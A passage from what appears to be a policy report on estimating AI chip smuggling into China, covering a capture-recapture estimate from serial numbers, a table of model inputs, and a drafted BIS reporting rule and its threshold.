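Investigators could try something similar before a registry exists, using server makers' sales lists. Suppose the known cases cover 40,000 serial numbers, and investigators separately collect 1,000 from restricted chips found in China. If 250 of the 1,000 belong to known cases, the detection rate is again 25 percent and the estimated total is 160,000 chips. The method works only if chips from known cases are no more likely than others to turn up in the Chinese sample. If large dealers attract both prosecutors and reporters, the overlap will be too high, which makes the estimate too low.

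| Input to the model | Present basis | What serial numbers would add |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in each case | Dollar values, indictments and press reports | A list of the chips each company received |
| Mix of models | Assumptions, such as 80 percent B200s | The model of each chip |
| Overlap between cases | Judgement | Any serial number that appears in two cases |
| Detection rate | Analogy with tax evasion and fraud | The share of missing chips that belong to known cases |
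| Arrival in China | A range for each case | Little, unless someone finds the chip there |

The last row would remain uncertain because a missing chip could be anywhere. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Random samples would also miss chips that never entered the registry, including many sold in the years Epoch AI's estimate covers.

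Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule that would collect much of the data. An owner who moved or sold more than 100 items classified under 4A090 within three months would have to send BIS each item's serial number, new owner and new location. Because 4A090 covers whole computers, a reseller could sell 100 eight-GPU servers every quarter, or 3,200 GPUs a year, without filing a report. The typical seller in the resale model handles about half that number.
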